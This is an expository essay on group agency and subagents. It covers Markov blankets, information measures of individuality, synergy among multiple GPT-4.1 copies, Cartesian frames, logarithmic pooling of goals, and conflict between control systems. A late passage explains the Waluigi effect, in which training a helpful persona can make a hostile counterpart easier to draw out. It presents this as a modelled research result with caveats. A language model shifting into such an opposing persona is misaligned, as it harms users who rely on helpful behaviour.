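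Kirchhoff and colleagues count a collection of Markov blankets as a larger system only if the joint behaviour of the parts feeds back to constrain them, so that the whole helps to sustain itself. They also describe two tendencies in every such system, one for the parts to integrate into the whole and the other for them to preserve their autonomy. This description fits a sales department reasonably well, but it includes no rule for determining which tendency will be stronger.

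They also raise an awkward example, in which two pendulum clocks hang from a movable beam and eventually swing in time. The pendulums are statistically independent given the beam's motion, so the beam is a Markov blanket. Each pendulum also carries information about the other, so it can be described as inferring what the other is doing. If the theory also applies to clocks, it may be too broad to explain anything about living things.

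Kirchhoff and colleagues answer by separating "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. A system with the adaptive form models what would follow from different actions and selects among them. An animal that can't swim, for example, keeps away from the riverbank without having to fall in first. A pendulum with the same ability would jump from beam to beam to find other pendulums. The distinction excludes the clocks, but it depends on whether a system chooses among possible futures. That criterion is close to Dennett's test, and the blanket contributes little to it.

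### Fitting a single agent to a group

Even if blankets nest, we can't assume that a group of active-inference agents behaves like a larger agent of the same sort. Conor Heins and colleagues found a case in which it does, in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022). Their collective of specially designed agents behaves exactly like a spin glass, a physicist's model of many tiny magnets that influence each other, and in doing so it carries out a form of inference at the level of the group. However, the match is "very fragile", because simple changes to the agents' models or interactions break it.

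In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) used a method that doesn't need an exact match. They simulated a group that plays a gambling machine with three levers. One lever returns a 1 on 80% of plays, and the other two each do so on 20%. One member passes the results to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal members, who each pick a lever. A last member then makes the group's move, choosing each lever with a probability equal to its share of the picks. This amounts to the random dictator rule, with a new draw every round.

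The researchers then fitted a model of a single agent to the group's moves, as a psychologist might fit one to a patient's choices. They estimated the agent's *action precision*, which is how consistently it takes the option it considers best. An agent with a precision near zero picks almost at random.

When the members were identical, the group had the same precision as each of them, which the lottery makes inevitable. When the members' precision varied, the group's rose with their average, though more slowly. The results changed a lot when the last member always chose the lever with the most picks. The group then became far more precise than its members, especially if it was large. To see why, suppose three members choose between two levers, and each picks the better one 70% of the time. A majority picks it with probability

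0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

With the lottery, the figure would stay at 0.7.

In the last experiment the members wanted different results, and the group's precision fell sharply. Suppose half the members want result 1 and pick the first lever, while the other half want result 2 and split evenly between the other two levers. The group plays the first lever half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Someone who saw only these moves could mistake the group for one careless agent that mildly prefers the first lever, even though every member has a clear preference. Waade and colleagues similarly point out that an agent with no preferences behaves just like one with very low precision.

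The simulation shows how to describe a group whose boundary we already know. The researchers placed the blanket by hand, estimated only one number and didn't compare their model with others. A school of fish would be a more natural case, and *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) models a whole school as having a belief about which direction gets darker.

### Measuring individuality

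Krakauer and colleagues look for individuals without assuming that they infer anything. In their account, an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. They measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. After dividing the variables into a system and its environment, they calculate two quantities:

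- *Autonomy* is the information that the system's present state gives about its next state.
- *Non-closure* is the information that the environment adds about the system's next state, once we know the system's present state.

A door that nobody touches stays as it is, so if it was equally likely to start open or shut, its autonomy is 1 bit and its non-closure is 0. A weathercock in a wind that blows at random from the east or west has an autonomy of 0 and a non-closure of 1 bit, because we can predict where it will point next only from the wind.

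To find an individual, we start with a small system and move variables into it from the environment. If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, we have probably captured more of the individual. We need both conditions because autonomy never falls when the system grows. If we add a neighbour's untouched door to the furniture maker, autonomy rises by 1 bit because the door stays as it is. But non-closure doesn't fall, because the door's state doesn't help predict the firm's.

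The result is a number, so individuality comes in degrees. We can repeat the search at several scales, treating the body as the environment of a cell and the population as the environment of the body. An ant and its colony can then both be individuals, each to its own degree. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies a strict version of the idea to populations of species. It looks for a set of populations that predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and for which adding any other population makes the prediction worse.

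Krakauer and colleagues warn that the choice of measurements and time scale matters, because the regularities may disappear over very short or very long intervals. The numbers are also hard to interpret. One measure is the information that a system's present state adds about its next state once we know the environment. In 2014 they expected single organisms to score highly on it, but in the revised paper, *The information theory of individuality*, they call it "colonial" individuality and use autonomy for organisms instead. These measures find things that persist, whether or not they have goals. For example, an untouched door has perfect closure and as much autonomy as a door can have.

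The search can also fail. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment. With one variable for each of the furniture maker's forty staff, that is over a trillion divisions, too many to check, so in practice we would have to add variables to the system one at a time. This misses any pair of variables that help only when we add both.

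### Synergy

Two variables can together determine a third even when neither alone gives any information about it. For example, a staircase light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule that logicians call *exclusive or*. Suppose each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. If we know the position of only one switch, the chance that the light is on is still one half, so either switch alone gives 0 bits of information about the light. If we know both positions, we know whether the light is on, so the pair gives 1 bit.

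*Synergy* is information that several sources give only jointly. Its opposite, *redundancy*, is information that each source gives on its own, as two thermometers in the same room do. Synergy can't be sufficient for a group agent, since the two switches have as much synergy as possible and nobody would call them an agent. It is still an appealing sign of one because it belongs to the whole and to none of the parts.

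In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested for synergy in groups of ten copies of the language model GPT-4.1. Each copy chooses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The copies can't communicate, and they don't know each other's numbers or the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all choose the same number, they usually fail. With a target of 63, for example, ten sixes make 60 and ten sevens make 70, so the total alternates between too low and too high. Human groups solve the task by settling into different roles.

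Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the copies received only the instructions for the game. In the second, each also received a persona, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In the third, each received a persona and was told to consider what the others might guess and to complement it.

The broadest measure is how well the group's error predicts its next error, minus how well each member's number predicts it. A positive result means the group carries information beyond what its members carry separately. After a correction for chance, the median was above zero in all three conditions. But only about 3.5% of the groups individually passed a test at the 5% level, and about 5% would pass by chance if there were no synergy. The evidence for synergy therefore comes from pooling the groups, and it doesn't show which of them had it.

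Another measure looks for synergy in pairs of members. When groups were tested individually, 37% of those with plain instructions passed, as did 44% of those with personas, but only 18% of those told to consider the other members. This last condition stood out for its alignment. It was the only one in which the numbers of three members, taken together, reliably predicted the group's next error. A third member added almost nothing to the best pair, which suggests redundancy more than synergy. These groups also had the most consistent differences between members.

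Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a mere collection of agents into an integrated group. The groups' success only modestly supports this, because success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy on its own predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). The instruction to consider others may have raised success by increasing synergy, but the estimated effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while the smallest model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop the swings.

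*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the experiment as an example of how to test whether a group is more than the sum of its parts. The experiment is more convincing as a method than as evidence of group agents. It also doesn't test how conflict affects a group, since every member had the same goal.

### From a boundary to an agent

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected in 2022 that a Markov blanket in a model need not be a boundary in the world. In a model where tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, for example, today's weather is a blanket between yesterday's and tomorrow's, but it isn't the boundary of any object. A blanket can also disappear when we describe the same thing differently. Suppose the workshop responds to the exact number of orders, but an analyst records only whether the order book is full. The book as recorded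 is no longer a blanket, even though the firm hasn't changed, because knowing demand still helps the analyst estimate the number of orders and so predict the late shift.

One response is to make a weaker claim. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* presents the free-energy principle as a way to model things that look "as if" they infer the properties of their surroundings. Waade and colleagues call the separation "statistical, and not necessarily also causal". This weaker claim fits a definition of agency based on prediction, but it means that blankets alone aren't enough to identify agents. A researcher still has to show that describing what is inside a blanket as an agent helps predict something.

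A stronger answer is to test the boundary by disturbing the system. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) studied grids of cells that change by fixed rules. Under one rule, based on whether a sum is odd or even, a square pattern splits into four separate individuals. Two copies of a pattern contain the same information, so their contents can't show that they are two individuals. But if we change one copy and the other carries on as before, we can tell them apart. Doubrovinski also proves that two systems can have identical histories and still contain different individuals. Passive recording can't reveal that difference, so the visitors to another planet would have to interfere with what they found.

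Richard Ngo objects on different grounds that active inference does not yet model strategic conflict between goals inside one agent. When parts of an agent make conflicting predictions, the standard approach averages them, weighted by each part's confidence. Suppose one part of a person "predicts" a room at 22 degrees and another predicts 18, with equal confidence. The average is 20. If the first part claims 26 instead, the average becomes 22, its original target. Any part that can learn from experience therefore has a reason to exaggerate, so the rule is not incentive-compatible.

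Ngo says that his understanding of active inference is incomplete, and he wants to extend the theory rather than discard it. Researchers have already used active inference to model separate agents in competitive games such as the prisoner's dilemma. If the parts of an agent are agents with blankets of their own, the same models could in principle apply to those parts. Waade and colleagues suggest adding members that work out whether others are cooperating, and messengers with reasons to lie. In the simulation they ran, the internal members never saw each other's picks, so none of them could exaggerate, threaten or make a deal, and their disagreement appeared only as noise in the group's behaviour.

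## Dividing one agent into several

Searching for statistical boundaries means starting from small parts and looking for the agents they make up. We can also start from a mathematical description of one agent and work out which smaller agents it could consist of. We divide the agent's options among the smaller agents if the description lists what it can do, or split its goal into several if the description represents what it wants.

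### Sharing out the options

Suppose Mia and Leo each have a button. Mia's button turns on a red lamp, and Leo's turns on a blue one. From Mia's point of view, the situation looks like this:

| | Leo presses | Leo waits |
|---|---|---|
| Mia presses | both lamps | red only |
| Mia waits | blue only | dark |

A table like this is a *Cartesian frame*. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) builds a frame from a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a rule that gives one possible world for each pair of an option and an environment. Here the rows are Mia's options, the columns are Leo's choices, which serve as her environments, and the worlds are the four combinations of lamps. Mia can freely choose the row but not the column.

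We can also treat the two of them as one team. The team's table has four rows (both press, only Mia presses, only Leo presses, neither presses) and a single column, because nothing outside the team affects the lamps. According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, a frame is one way of dividing up the world and not a basic feature of it, so neither table is more correct than the other. But the agent controls more in the team's table. The team can make sure that exactly one lamp is on, while Mia alone can only decide whether the red one is on.

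We get from the team's table to Mia's by moving Leo's choice from the rows to the columns, which makes Leo part of Mia's environment. Mia is then a *multiplicative* subagent of the team. The name fits because the team has 2 × 2 = 4 options, one for each pair of choices by Mia and Leo. In general, the definition uses three sets, X, Y and Z, and a rule that gives a world for each combination of their members. The whole agent chooses from X and Y together and faces Z. The subagent chooses only from X and faces Y and Z. In the example, Z has one member. If the power could also fail, Z would have two members, and Mia's table would have four columns.

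An *additive* subagent faces the same environments as the larger agent but has fewer options. If the team promises never to turn on both lamps, its table loses a row. Adding that row to the remaining three restores the original team. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road. If she rules out the country road, the driver with two options is an additive subagent of the driver with all three.

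Garrabrant first published the theory in 2020 as a series of posts. One of them, *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, describes the difference as fewer options versus less refined options. The team that made the promise can't bring about "both lamps". Mia can still end up in any of the four worlds, but her choice only narrows them to two. The post also names whatever completes a subagent. A football player's "sister" is the rest of the team. A person who has promised to carry an umbrella has a "brother", the version of that person who promised not to carry one.

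Both kinds are special cases of one relation. One agent is a subagent of another if it plays a game whose result is the other agent's choice. A footballer plays such a game with her teammates, and the result is what the team does. Her environment consists of her teammates and everything the team faces, such as the rival team and the referee. An agent that has made a promise plays the game alone, but it can't reach every result.

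Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relation combines the two kinds. The larger agent first gives up some options, and then some of it becomes part of the environment. For example, when some children choose to play football instead of baseball, they give up everything they could have done as a baseball team. Alice is then one player on the football team, and the other players are part of her environment.

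*Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, another post in the series, defends treating the two kinds of subagent as one concept, partly because one short definition covers both. But only the multiplicative kind divides an agent into parts that act side by side. A firm with an export contract and the same firm without it are two possible versions of one firm, so they never have to work together as a sales department and a workshop do.

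Multiplicative divisions are not unique. We divided the team into someone who controls the red lamp and someone who controls the blue one. We could also divide it into one subagent that decides whether the red lamp is on and another that decides whether the lamps match. Together, these choices also determine the world, so the "matcher" meets the definition as well as Leo does, although nobody in the room has that job. We can't tell from the team's table which division follows the boundaries between people.

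The relation can also hold in both directions. In an example from *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or leave the choice to Bob:

| | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| Alice picks cake | cake | cake |
| Alice picks pie | pie | pie |
| Alice lets Bob decide | cake | pie |

As a team, Alice and Bob choose cake or pie, and Alice is a subagent of that team. If she commits to deciding for herself, her table loses its last row and its two columns become identical. The theory treats frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns, so the new Alice is equivalent to the whole team. She is also an additive subagent of the old Alice. The old Alice and the team are therefore subagents of each other, even though their frames are not equivalent. Two different positive whole numbers, by contrast, can't divide each other.

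What counts as a duplicate depends on how finely we describe the world. If we record only how many lamps are on, it no longer matters which of the two people pressed, and the team has three distinct options instead of four. Garrabrant and colleagues give an exact rule for moving a frame to a coarser description, which makes it easier to compare a firm described as a whole with the same firm described department by department.

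Kulveit objects that frames represent actions better than goals, and the lamps also show why this matters. If Mia and Leo both want the lamps to match, they will try to coordinate. If Mia wants them to match and Leo wants them to differ, each will want to undo what the other has done. The tables are the same in both cases, so the frames don't distinguish cooperation from conflict.

We can add utilities to a frame. In the driver's table, the worlds are numbers that show how much she likes each result. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a full theory of utility to be fairly easy to add, and they leave probabilities over environments to future work. With both, we could ask whether a team maximises expected utility, as we can for a person. But we would first need to know what the team wants, and listing Mia's and Leo's utilities for each world doesn't determine that without a rule for combining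 them.

### Goals as probability distributions

Lee and colleagues provide such a rule by starting from goals. Their agents are probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes, all with probabilities above zero. As in active inference, a goal is a kind of prediction, so an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to finding itself petting one. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome:

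Wᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o).

Here i labels the agent, o is the outcome, Pᵢ(o) is the probability and Wᵢ(o) is the utility. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.7 gives a utility of −0.357, and a probability of 0.001 gives −6.908. Utilities are never positive, and those closer to zero are better. Lee and colleagues use the logarithm because developers train most neural networks, including language models, to give the training data as high a log probability as possible. They therefore take log probability to be the utility that a network implicitly maximises.

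Suppose a group has n members with distributions P₁ to Pₙ. Each member also has a weight, β₁ to βₙ, which measures its influence. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. The *linear pool* takes a weighted average:

P(o) = β₁ × P₁(o) + … + βₙ × Pₙ(o).

The *logarithmic pool* takes a weighted product and rescales it:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z.

Z is the sum of these products over all the outcomes, and dividing by it makes the group's probabilities add up to 1.

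The linear pool is equivalent to the random dictator rule, with each member's weight as its chance of being chosen. The logarithmic pool works more like a veto. If we allow probabilities of zero, any member with a positive weight can rule out an outcome by giving it zero, however much the others favour it. Under the linear pool, an outcome keeps some probability as long as one member with a positive weight gives it some.

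The logarithmic pool also follows from averaging the members' utilities, which here are their log probabilities. We take the weighted average for each outcome, then exponentiate and rescale the results to get probabilities. Economists often define a group's utility as a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports this under certain conditions. Many neural networks also end by exponentiating and rescaling scores to get probabilities. If such a network first adds up scores from several components, it combines the components by a logarithmic pool.

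### An example with three products

Suppose the furniture maker's next product will be a table, a bench or a wardrobe. Sales and the workshop have equal weight, and both like the table best. Sales would accept the bench but strongly opposes the wardrobe, while the workshop would accept the wardrobe but strongly opposes the bench.

| | Table | Bench | Wardrobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
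| Workshop | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.299 |
| Firm, linear pool | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Firm, logarithmic pool | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root. This gives 0.7 for the table and √(0.299 × 0.001) = 0.0173 for each of the others. These numbers add up to 0.7346, and dividing each by that total gives the last row.

To see whether sales gains by being part of the firm, Lee and colleagues compare two expected utilities, both calculated with sales's own utilities. If sales decided alone, its expected utility would be

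0.7 × (−0.357) + 0.299 × (−1.207) + 0.001 × (−6.908) = −0.618.

Under the logarithmic pool, it is

0.953 × (−0.357) + 0.0235 × (−1.207) + 0.0235 × (−6.908) = −0.531.

Sales therefore gains about 0.087. The workshop gains the same amount, because its numbers mirror those of sales.

Lee and colleagues call this difference the *welfare gap* and prove that it always equals

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

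Δᵢ is member i's gain, Pᵢ is that member's distribution, and P is the group's. H is *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a distribution is. We calculate it by multiplying each probability by its logarithm, adding up the results and changing the sign. It is zero if one outcome is certain and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the group's distribution is from the member's. It is the average of log P(o) − log Pᵢ(o) when outcomes occur with the group's probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For sales, the formula gives

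0.6176 − 0.2225 − 0.3085 = 0.0866.

The two pools each minimize a weighted average of the KL divergences between the group's distribution P and the members' distributions Pᵢ. Because KL divergence isn't symmetric, the direction matters. The logarithmic pool minimizes the average of KL(P‖Pᵢ), while the linear pool minimizes that of KL(Pᵢ‖P).

The gain in the example depends on how strongly each department opposes the other's second choice. Suppose sales gives the bench 0.29 and the wardrobe 0.01, and the workshop does the reverse. The firm's distribution becomes about (0.867, 0.067, 0.067), and each department now loses about 0.044.

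To see why, we can follow the probability that sales had placed on the bench. In the original example, the firm moves 0.253 of it to the table, which sales prefers, and 0.0225 to the wardrobe. Each unit moved to the table is worth 0.851 to sales, and each unit moved to the wardrobe costs it 5.700, so the result is

0.253 × 0.851 − 0.0225 × 5.700 = 0.087.

With the milder opinions, the firm moves less to the table and more than twice as much to the wardrobe:

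0.167 × 0.881 − 0.0567 × 3.367 = −0.044.

The wardrobe is now less bad for sales, but the firm is much more likely to choose it. So both departments do better when each is more hostile to the other's second choice. Their near-vetoes all but rule out the bench and the wardrobe, which leaves the table that both wanted.

### When every member can gain

If there are only two outcomes, it is impossible for one member to gain without another losing. Suppose the firm must either launch a product or not, and a department gives the launch a probability of xᵢ. If the firm gives it a probability of x, the welfare gap is

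Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ ÷ (1 − xᵢ)).

The logarithm is positive if the department favours the launch, so such a department gains only if the firm is more likely to launch than the department would be alone. But the pooled probability always lies between the members' probabilities. If sales gives the launch a probability of 0.9 and the workshop gives it 0.6, the firm gives it 0.786, so the workshop gains 0.075 and sales loses 0.250. If the departments favour opposite options, both lose.

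With a third outcome, all the members can gain by moving probability from outcomes that one of them opposes to one that they all like. Lee and colleagues prove that this is possible for any number of members and any weights, as long as no member has all the weight. In their construction, every member gives a high probability to a shared default and a small probability to a private outcome that the others almost rule out. Pooling nearly eliminates the private outcomes, just as it nearly eliminates the bench and the wardrobe.

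Under the linear pool, the members can't all gain, however many outcomes there are. The average of different distributions is more uncertain than the members are on average, so the weighted average of H(Pᵢ) − H(P) is negative. Subtracting the divergence lowers it further, so at least one member must lose. In the original example, sales and the workshop would each lose about 0.85 under the linear pool, even though they have the same favourite. Lee and colleagues attribute this result to the risk that a lottery picks a dictator whose preferences oppose the others'.

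The members must also differ enough from the group for all of them to gain. Lee and colleagues prove that copying an agent several times and changing each copy slightly cannot make every copy gain. The small changes must cancel to keep the pool the same, so to a first approximation any copy's gain comes with another's loss. The theorem does not cover the special case in which these first-order effects are all zero. With larger differences, everyone can gain. If a distribution can be split so that every part gains, so can every distribution close enough to it.

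In some groups, no choice of weights lets every member gain. Suppose three departments each give 0.8 to their own favourite product and 0.1 to each of the other two. A department gains only if the firm gives its favourite more than 0.8. The other two departments always keep that figure below 0.8, so all three lose. With equal weights, the firm gives each product one third and each department loses 0.97. Even if one department has 90% of the weight, that department's favourite gets only 0.745. Lee and colleagues use distributions of this kind to prove that such groups exist.

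### Every agent divides in endless ways

The formula for combining agents also lets us divide one. Lee and colleagues prove that every agent in their model splits into as many distinct subagents as we like, and they give a method for splitting it. We choose all but one of the subagents freely, then solve for the last.

Suppose the firm gives the table, bench and wardrobe probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. We can divide it into two subagents of equal weight, one of which has the opposite preferences, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). To find the other, we square each of the firm's probabilities and divide by the first subagent's probability for the same item. This gives 1.25, 0.3 and 0.08, which rescale to about (0.767, 0.184, 0.049). Pooling the two subagents gives exactly the firm's original probabilities.

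Any other choice with positive probabilities would have worked too. Lee and colleagues also prove that we can fix several subagents in advance and still complete the division by adding at least two more. Someone who suspects that the firm contains a faction that wants to launch the wardrobe can therefore always find a division that includes it, as can someone who suspects a faction that wants the bench. Such a division is therefore no evidence for either suspicion.

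In arithmetic, factorisation is informative because it allows only whole numbers. If we allowed fractions, 60 would be divisible by every number except zero; for example, 60 = 7 × 60/7. Distributions behave like fractions, because we can always choose the last subagent's distribution to compensate for the others. To get something like prime factors, we would need to further restrict what counts as a subagent, such as by requiring evidence that it corresponds to a real department or part of a network.

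The divisions are consistent across levels. Suppose sales, with a weight of ½, consists of a showroom team and an export team with equal influence. We can pool the two teams to get sales and then pool sales with the workshop, or we can pool both teams and the workshop at once, giving each team a weight of ¼. The result is the same, because raising a product to a power is the same as raising each factor to that power.

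The gains, however, don't carry over from one level to the next. Here is one way to divide the sales department from the original example:

| | Table | Bench | Wardrobe | Gain from joining the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales as a whole | 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.087 |
| Showroom team | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.00001 | −0.028 |
| Export team | 0.637 | 0.272 | 0.091 | 0.343 |

The showroom team loses because it hates the wardrobe so much that even a 2.4% chance of it outweighs what the team gains from the table. We could make the showroom team's loss as large as we liked by lowering its probability for the wardrobe further and adjusting the export team to match, without changing anything for sales, the workshop or the firm. Lee and colleagues use this method to prove that a whole can gain while one of its parts loses. If the teams were identical to sales, or similar enough, each would gain as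 sales does.

So we can't tell from a firm's behavior whether every part of it benefits. That depends on how we divide the firm and how many levels down we go. Although the pool is scale-free, a group that benefits every member at one level may not benefit every member at the level below.

Lee and colleagues use their model to explain the *Waluigi effect*, in which training a language model to be helpful can make the opposite behaviour easier to draw out. The effect is named after the hostile counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. They treat the language model as a logarithmic pool of personas and suppose that a benevolent one, Luigi, gains weight while the model's overall behaviour stays close to what it was. Something must then cancel Luigi's influence, and they prove that if no persona on Luigi's side loses weight, an opposing one, Waluigi, must gain weight. They also prove that,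 to a first approximation, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, given the same limit on how much the model may change. The first result depends largely on the assumption that overall behaviour barely changes, which may not hold when training is meant to change it. Lee and colleagues also caution that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" only name components of a probability model, which may not be identifiable in a trained network.

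### Gains that come from certainty

The welfare gap is a questionable measure of whether members benefit. The divergence in the formula is never negative, so a member can gain only if H(P) is smaller than H(Pᵢ), meaning the group is more certain than the member. A group in which everyone gains must therefore be more certain than any of its members.

But a member could have become more certain without a group. If sales always launched the table, its expected utility would be −0.357, an improvement of 0.261 on deciding by its own distribution and three times what it gains from the firm. A sales department that maximised expected utility would always choose the table. In the model it doesn't, because a single distribution represents both what it wants and how it behaves.

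The proof that a whole can gain while a part loses relies on the same effect. It pools an agent with a sharper copy of itself, which ranks the outcomes in the same order but puts more probability on the favourite. Suppose the agent is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the sharper copy is about (0.885, 0.111, 0.004). At equal weights, they pool to about (0.783, 0.196, 0.022). The original agent gains 0.213 and the sharper copy loses 0.272. Since both rank the outcomes identically, the gain and the loss don't come from a conflict over goals.

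The same problem is easier to see when agents' utilities are separate from their distributions, a case Lee and colleagues also consider. Suppose there are three agents and three actions. Each agent takes a different action 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time, but wants the action that the next agent usually takes. Alone, each agent gets what it wants 5% of the time. Their pool gives each action a probability of one third, so each agent gets what it wants much more often. But the agents would do better still if each took the action it wanted.

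A network's training doesn't favour certainty in this way, because the log probability is averaged over real text, and a network scores best by matching how often each word actually follows. The welfare gap instead averages it over what the group itself does, so a member scores best if the group always picks that member's favourite. The argument from training therefore supports using a logarithm, but not treating a more certain group as better.

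We could remove the reward for certainty by adding the entropy of the resulting distribution to each agent's expected utility. Each agent would then score highest under its own distribution, which fits the idea that the distribution is its goal. But joining a group would change its score by −KL(P‖Pᵢ), which is never positive, so no agent could gain from joining, however many outcomes there are. Lee and colleagues' result that everyone can gain therefore depends on how they measure welfare, unlike their results about how agents divide and recombine.

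The model also takes each member's distribution as given, although a member may have reason to misrepresent it. Suppose sales reports a probability of 0.0001 for the wardrobe instead of its true 0.001, and adds the difference to its probability for the bench. The firm becomes less likely to launch the wardrobe, and sales's gain, measured by its true utilities, rises from 0.087 to 0.191. Ngo's objection to averaging predictions in active inference therefore also applies to the logarithmic pool he helped to study.

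## Why opposed goals produce conflict and wasted effort

A pool combines its members' goals in a single calculation before anyone acts. In most real groups, members act separately on the same world, so one can spend effort undoing what another has done. The furniture maker's sales department might talk a customer into a special table, and the workshop might then talk the customer out of it. Both departments would have spent time without changing what the customer buys.

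### Two controllers and one variable

William Powers set out *perceptual control theory* in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). The theory describes living things as control systems, which sense a quantity, compare it with a target and act to reduce the difference, or error. Powers arranged these systems in layers, with higher ones regulating lower ones. In passages quoted in *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013), he says conflict occurs when two systems try to hold the same quantity at different levels. Neither can remove its own error without causing one for the other.

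Suppose two controllers act on a variable v, which is the sum of their pushes. The low controller has a target of 10 and the high controller has a target of 20. Each pushes with a force of k × (r − v), where r is its target and k is its *gain*, which measures how strongly it reacts to an error. Adding the two pushes gives

v = k × (10 − v) + k × (20 − v),

so

v = 30k ÷ (1 + 2k).

The table shows where v settles for different gains:

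| | v | Low controller's push | High controller's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| High controller alone, gain 100 | 19.8 | none | 19.8 |
| Both with gain 100 | 14.93 | −493 | 507 |
| Both with gain 200 | 14.96 | −993 | 1,007 |
| Low with gain 100, high with gain 200 | 16.6 | −661 | 678 |

When the low controller is also active, the high controller pushes about 26 times as hard and gets a worse result. Doubling both gains doubles the effort but barely changes v. Powers thought the worst aspect of conflict was that it becomes more violent and disabling as the control systems get better.

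Someone who sees only v would not notice the conflict. They would see a stable value that neither controller wants, and an outside force of 50 would move it by only 0.25. The two pushes add up to 200 × (15 − v), so the pair affects v exactly as one controller with a gain of 200 and a target of 15 would. By the test of prediction, we could treat the pair as an agent that wants 15. We can detect the conflict only if we also look at the effort, because a single controller would hold v at 14.93 with a push of 14.93, while the pair uses pushes of about 500 in each direction.

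The variable is stable only while the controllers can still push harder. Suppose neither can push harder than 300, and outside forces alone would put v at 15. Both controllers then push as hard as they can and cancel each other out, so outside forces alone determine v and can move it anywhere between 13 and 17 without either controller being able to respond. Powers wrote that conflict removes parts of the brain's organisation from action "as effectively as if they had been cut out with a knife".

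Some controllers keep adding to their push for as long as an error remains, as two people do on opposite sides of a swinging door. Suppose both controllers start with no push and at each step add half of their current error to it. The variable v reaches 15 at the first step and stays there, while every later step takes 2.5 off the low controller's push and adds 2.5 to the high controller's. After another hundred steps, the pushes are −245 and 260. In *Cycles of Conflict*, McClelland (2014) used perceptual control theory to build a computer model of how conflicts develop over time. He offered it as an alternative to the sociologist Randall Collins's theory of escalation, which relies on feedback loops but doesn't specify them mathematically.

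Opposed goals can also disable an agent that takes directions from both sides. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* gives the example of Harry, who searches blindfolded for a ball while other players call "warmer" or "colder". John is guiding him to a red ball and Frank to a green one on the opposite side. Harry can follow one and ignore the other if he can tell their voices apart. Otherwise, he hears "warmer" and "colder" at once and may never reach either ball.

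### Contests for a prize

Members can also waste effort by competing for something that only one of them can have. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled such a contest as a lottery in which each rival's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Suppose sales and the workshop both want a spare room that is worth £100 to either of them, and each can spend staff time on lobbying the director. If sales spends x and the workshop spends y, sales expects to gain

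100 × x/(x + y) − x.

Spending one more pound raises the first term by about 100 × y/(x + y)², so sales should stop spending when this equals 1. The workshop faces the same problem, so in equilibrium x = y. The condition becomes 100/(4x) = 1, which gives x = 25. The departments therefore spend a total of £50 competing for a room worth £100, and each has an even chance of getting it, which a coin toss would have given them for free.

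The same calculation for n equal rivals and a prize worth V shows that each spends V(n − 1)/n², for a total of

V(n − 1)/n.

If ten departments wanted the room, each would spend £9, or £90 in total. Each would expect to gain £1, compared with £25 when only two compete.

The departments would do better if they agreed to spend £1 each, since each would then expect to gain £49. But if the workshop keeps to the agreement, sales can raise its spending to £9, win nine times out of ten and expect to gain £81.

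In the model, spending is a pure loss, which is not always accurate. If two firms compete for an order by designing better chairs, the customer gets a better chair, whereas lobbying the director for a room produces no comparable benefit.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Members can waste effort even when they aren't competing for a prize. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Sales and the workshop faced a prisoner's dilemma when they chose whether to share their plans. By withholding them, they lost two points in total.

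*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers who would each most like to kill the other by stealth, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings can't help either, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other for breaking the promise.

The two controllers face the same dilemma if they can choose their gains. Suppose each wants to keep its cost low, and counts 1,000 units of its own effort as being as bad as one unit of error. Their costs are as follows, with the low controller's first:

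| | High controller keeps gain of 100 | High controller doubles it |
|---|---|---|
| Low controller keeps gain of 100 | 5.4, 5.6 | 7.3, 4.1 |
| Low controller doubles it | 3.9, 7.4 | 6.0, 6.0 |

Each controller is better off doubling, whatever the other does. But when both double, both end up worse off than before, as in an arms race.

### Purely and partly opposed goals

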